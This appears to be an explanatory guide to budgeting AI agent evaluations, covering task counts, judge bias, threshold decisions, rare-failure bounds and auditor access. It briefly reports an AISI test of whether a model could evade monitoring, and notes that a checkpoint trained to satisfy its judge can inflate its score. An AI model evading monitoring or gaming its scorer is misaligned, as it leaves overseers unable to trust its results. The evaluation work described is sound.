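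Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. In the earlier example of two similar models, the difference between them has a standard error of 6.5 points when each model runs the same 50 tasks once. An evaluator then has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 18 points. With 20 tasks, the gap would have to be about 29 points for the same chance of detection.

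Small improvements are far more expensive to detect. To detect a two-point difference on those 50 tasks with the same reliability, the developer would have to run each task 71 times per checkpoint. At $10 a run, each checkpoint would cost more than $35,000 to evaluate. Spreading the runs over a larger fixed set of tasks wouldn't reduce the cost. A developer who needs to detect two-point differences every week therefore needs tasks that cost cents to run.

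Anthropic also recommends keeping both capability tests, which contain tasks the agent mostly fails, and regression tests, which contain tasks it should nearly always pass. Regression tests reveal when an update has broken something, and they need fewer runs. At a 98% pass rate, the variance of a single run is about a thirteenth of its variance at 50%, so running 200 tasks once each gives a standard error of 1 point instead of 3.5.

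Two situations call for extra spending. The first is when the developer trained a checkpoint to satisfy the same judge that now scores it. The judge's bias may have grown during training, in which case it will no longer cancel when checkpoints are compared. About fifty expert labels on each finalist would reveal a large shift. The second is when the developer picks the best of many checkpoints, because luck probably raised the winner's score. The developer should test the winner again on tasks not used to choose it, and publish that score.

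### Deciding whether a model is under a limit

A release decision compares a score with a fixed limit, so the judge's bias no longer cancels. The number of tasks needed depends mainly on how close the model is to the limit. This table shows how many tasks give an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls below a limit of 50%, if each task is run once and scored correctly.

| True success rate | Tasks needed |
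|---|---|
| 30% | about 40 |
| 40% | about 190 |
| 45% | about 780 |
| 48% | about 4,900 |

An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can test in stages and stop early if the answer is clear. But stopping at the first significant result makes false alarms more likely. If a model's true rate is exactly at the limit and the evaluator computes an ordinary 95% interval at five equally spaced points, at least one interval will exclude the limit about 14% of the time.

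A simple remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% risk among them. With 400 tasks and a check after every 100, each interval needs 98.75% confidence, which means multiplying the standard error by 2.5 instead of 1.96. A model with a true rate of 30% would then pass at the first check about 95% of the time, ending the evaluation with three quarters of the budget unspent. A model with a true rate of 45% would remain undecided after all 400 tasks about two times in three. The evaluator should also decide beforehand how to treat an undecided model. In a safety test, the cautious choice is to treat it as over the limit.

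None of this is possible without a stated threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have reached it. Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's decision on a threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at the company about 1.9-fold and possibly 3-fold. An estimate this uncertain can show whether a model has reached a threshold only if the threshold lies well outside the estimate's range.

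OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds, which it calls indicative, and comparing scores with them shows that having too few questions is rarely the only problem. One biology test has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but would have scored 90% if OpenAI had counted its refusals as successes. Adding questions would reduce the standard error, which is about 5 or 6 points, but not the 27-point gap between those two scores. The money would be better spent testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did in several of its other biology tests.

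The threshold a model is compared with can also be uncertain. On a test of 108 questions about laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45% with refusals counted as successes, and the simplest 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%. The threshold of 54%, which OpenAI describes as the 80th percentile of human experts, comes from 19 scientists. If they are a random sample of experts, a 95% interval for that percentile runs from the eighth-best score among them to the best. Recruiting more scientists could improve the decision as much as writing more questions.

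### Ruling out rare failures

Some claims concern events that should almost never happen, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. The evaluator hopes to see none at all. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible,

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

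Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table shows how many trials without a failure an evaluator needs, and the total cost at $10.50 to run and score each trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about $3,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about $31,400 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about $315,000 |

A single failure raises the bound from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$. If the developer then repairs the model, the trial count restarts at zero because the earlier trials tested a different model.

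OpenAI's hacking tests show how little a few trials can rule out. Its ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at a simulated attack, which left success rates of up to 17% plausible. When OpenAI later gave it 30 attempts, it succeeded once. If the true rate were 1 in 30, all 16 attempts would fail more than half the time. The bound is even weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI measures whether the agent succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, and a 17% chance on each attempt gives an 89% chance of that.

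The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 random prompts 30 times each and sees no failures in the 3,000 runs. If every run were independent, the bound would be 0.1%. If the model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3%. Without evidence about how much behaviour varies between runs, the evaluator can safely claim only the 3% bound for new prompts. New prompts are therefore much more useful than repeats, unless the concern is a rare failure on one particular request.

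A scorer that misses failures weakens the bound further. If a judge that catches a share $d$ of harmful responses flags none of the $n$ it scores, the bound becomes roughly $3/(nd)$. The evaluator needs a set of known harmful responses to estimate $d$. False alarms are less serious, because experts can check every flagged response. A judge that flags 3% of safe responses would send experts about 90 of 2,995, which would cost $4,500 at $50 per review.

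When a model fails every trial of a test for a dangerous capability, it may lack the capability, or the task may be impossible. Anthropic warns that when leading models fail a task across many trials, the task is usually broken, and advises writing a reference solution to prove that each task can be solved. OpenAI runs a related check by repeating its simulated attacks with hints. GPT-5 solved none of them unaided but two with hints, so at least those two were solvable.

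### Dividing $20,000

A hypothetical evaluator has $20,000 and 400 tasks and wants to know a model's success rate on all tasks of this kind. A run costs $10, a judge's score $0.50 and an expert label $50. The model passes half the tasks, and the variance components are again 0.16 and 0.09. The judge wrongly passes 7 of every 100 answers and wrongly fails 3, so it disagrees with the experts on 10% of answers and overstates the success rate by 4 percentage points.

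If all the money goes to runs and judge scores, it buys $20{,}000/10.50\approx1{,}904$ runs, or nearly five per task. The variance is

$$\frac{0.16}{400}+\frac{0.09}{1{,}904}\approx0.00045,$$

for a standard error of 2.1 points. With the bias of 4 points, the total error is $\sqrt{4^2+2.1^2}$, or about 4.5 points.

Running each task once instead costs $4,200 with judge scores. The remaining $15,800 pays for 316 expert labels on a random part of the answers, which the evaluator uses to correct the judge. The bias disappears, and the variance is

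$$\frac{0.16}{400}+\frac{0.09}{400}+0.10\left(\frac{1}{316}-\frac{1}{400}\right)\approx0.00069,$$

for a total error of 2.6 points. The last term is the price of labelling only some of the answers. The same calculation with two runs per task leaves $11,600 for 232 labels. An evaluator could also do without the judge and pay $60 for each run and its expert label, which covers 333 tasks.

| Design | Expert labels | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) | Total error if the judge's bias were 1 point |
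|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, 4.8 runs each, judge only | 0 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 400 tasks, two runs each, judge corrected | 232 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 400 tasks, one run each, judge corrected | 316 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 333 tasks, one run each, experts only | 333 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The three designs with expert labels perform similarly, so an evaluator who picks the second-best of them loses very little, but leaving the experts out makes the results much worse. The judge is barely worth using at these prices, because experts still label about four fifths of the answers.

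In the last column, the only changed assumption is that the judge wrongly passes 5.5 answers in every 100 and wrongly fails 4.5. It would still disagree with the experts on 10% of answers, but its bias would be only 1 point. Using the judge alone would then be the best design, as it is whenever the bias is below about 1.6 points. But the evaluator can't know whether the bias is that small without labels, and even with 316 labels, the estimate of the bias has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Someone who already has several hundred labels from a similar evaluation might reasonably risk using the judge alone, but anyone else should buy the labels.

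Suppose that 24 of the 400 runs crash because of a network fault. The worst-case bounds on the score are then 6 points apart, too large a gap to ignore when the 95% margin is about 5 points on either side. Rerunning and scoring the 24 is one of the best uses of the budget, because it costs $252, the same as five expert labels, and giving up five labels raises the total error by only about a hundredth of a point.

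### What changes for an outside auditor

A developer often only needs to know whether a new model is safer than the last one, but an auditor usually has to say whether it is safe enough, in a form that others can check. An auditor should therefore spend a larger share of the budget than a developer on expert labels and task coverage, and a smaller share on repeats.

Auditors also have less time and access. The UK's AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring. It finished four tests that did not involve agents but could not complete the agent tests, and said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs. AISI therefore made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

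Small samples limit other audits. The security firm Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 a set of hacking challenges, with 50 turns for each, and the model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. If the hard challenges were a random sample, GPT-5 could still solve up to about half of all such challenges. The four failures alone are therefore not enough to support Pattern Labs' conclusion that GPT-5 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

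Safeguards can also prevent auditors from measuring a model's capabilities. GPT-5 with its normal safeguards refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form tests, so those tests could measure its capabilities only in a version trained not to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model released with two levels of safeguards. An auditor who can use only the public version is measuring the model and its safeguards together. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers of the earlier Claude Fable 5 got refusals on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The model ranked at or near the top when an older Claude model answered the refused questions in its place, and lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

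Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service is a natural reference for how its model should perform, but may offer weaker data security than other providers. Evaluators with private benchmarks may therefore have to send their tasks to another provider and pay to check it.

Official guidance on resources is mostly qualitative. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for evaluation teams to have adequate time, staff, engineering support and computing budgets, including enough for long runs and reruns. AISI is working on a more specific approach called minimum informative budgets, in which evaluators raise the compute limit until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to forecast results at high limits from runs that use less compute, which would help auditors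 who lack the budget for many long attempts.

### Fresh runs or the developer's transcripts

An auditor can avoid paying for runs by rescoring a random sample of the developer's transcripts. Suppose the developer in the $20,000 example has already run all 400 tasks ten times and scored the 4,000 results with the same judge. The auditor could spend the whole budget on 400 expert labels and use them to correct the developer's score. The total error would be 2.5 points, barely better than the 2.6 from fresh runs, because even with fresh runs most of the budget goes to labels.

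Rescoring saves much more when runs are expensive. If each run cost $100, the auditor could afford only 133 fresh runs with expert labels, for a total error of 4.3 points, while rescoring would still give a total error of 2.5 points.

These figures depend on the transcripts being complete and genuine. A developer might have left out failed runs, used a different version of the model or given it a weaker harness in a test of dangerous abilities. Expert labels would reveal none of this, since they only correct the scores of the transcripts the auditor receives. The auditor should ask for a list of every run the developer started and draw the sample without the developer's involvement. It also helps to get a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set of transcripts from the developer before the draw, so that nobody can change them afterwards without being detected.

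As a partial check, the auditor can do one fresh run of a random 100 of the tasks for $1,050, score the results with the same judge and compare them with the developer's averages on those tasks. The difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so the check would probably catch a discrepancy of 9 points but would usually miss one of 2 or 3. That is enough to detect a different model or a badly handicapped harness. Even with this check, rescoring isn't a substitute for fresh runs when a model is close to a limit and the developer would gain from staying under it.

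### A procedure

The steps below use the figures from the $20,000 example, but the order suits most evaluations.

1. Set the target. Before any runs, write down the kind of task, the harness, the compute limit and the decision that depends on the result. If there is a limit, fix the number of checks and what happens to an undecided model. List the error messages that will justify a rerun.

2. Run a pilot. Run a random 50 tasks twice and have experts label one answer to each, for $3,550. The main evaluation can reuse all of this except the 50 second runs, so the pilot really costs $525, or about ten labels. It gives rough variance components and prices, and often exposes faulty tasks. It can't show that the judge is good enough to use alone, because 50 labels estimate the bias with a standard error of about 4.5 points.

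3. Allocate the money. Calculate the total error of three or four designs, once with a low guess for the judge's bias and once with a high one. Choose a design that does acceptably under both, even if another looks slightly better under one of them.

4. Keep a reserve. Holding back 10% of the budget would leave 276 labels instead of 316 and raise the total error by less than 0.1 points. Use the reserve for crashed runs and suspicious tasks first, then spend whatever is left on more randomly chosen labels.

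5. Report the result with two intervals, one for these tasks and one for all tasks of this kind. Give the number of tasks, runs and labels, the compute limit, the share of missing results and the total cost. Publish scores for each task where that is safe, and record any later corrections. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a proposal that companies should always say what changed when they revise a published figure. OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra in September, when it corrected the model's scores on the HealthBench medical test and explained that the original runs had been misconfigured.
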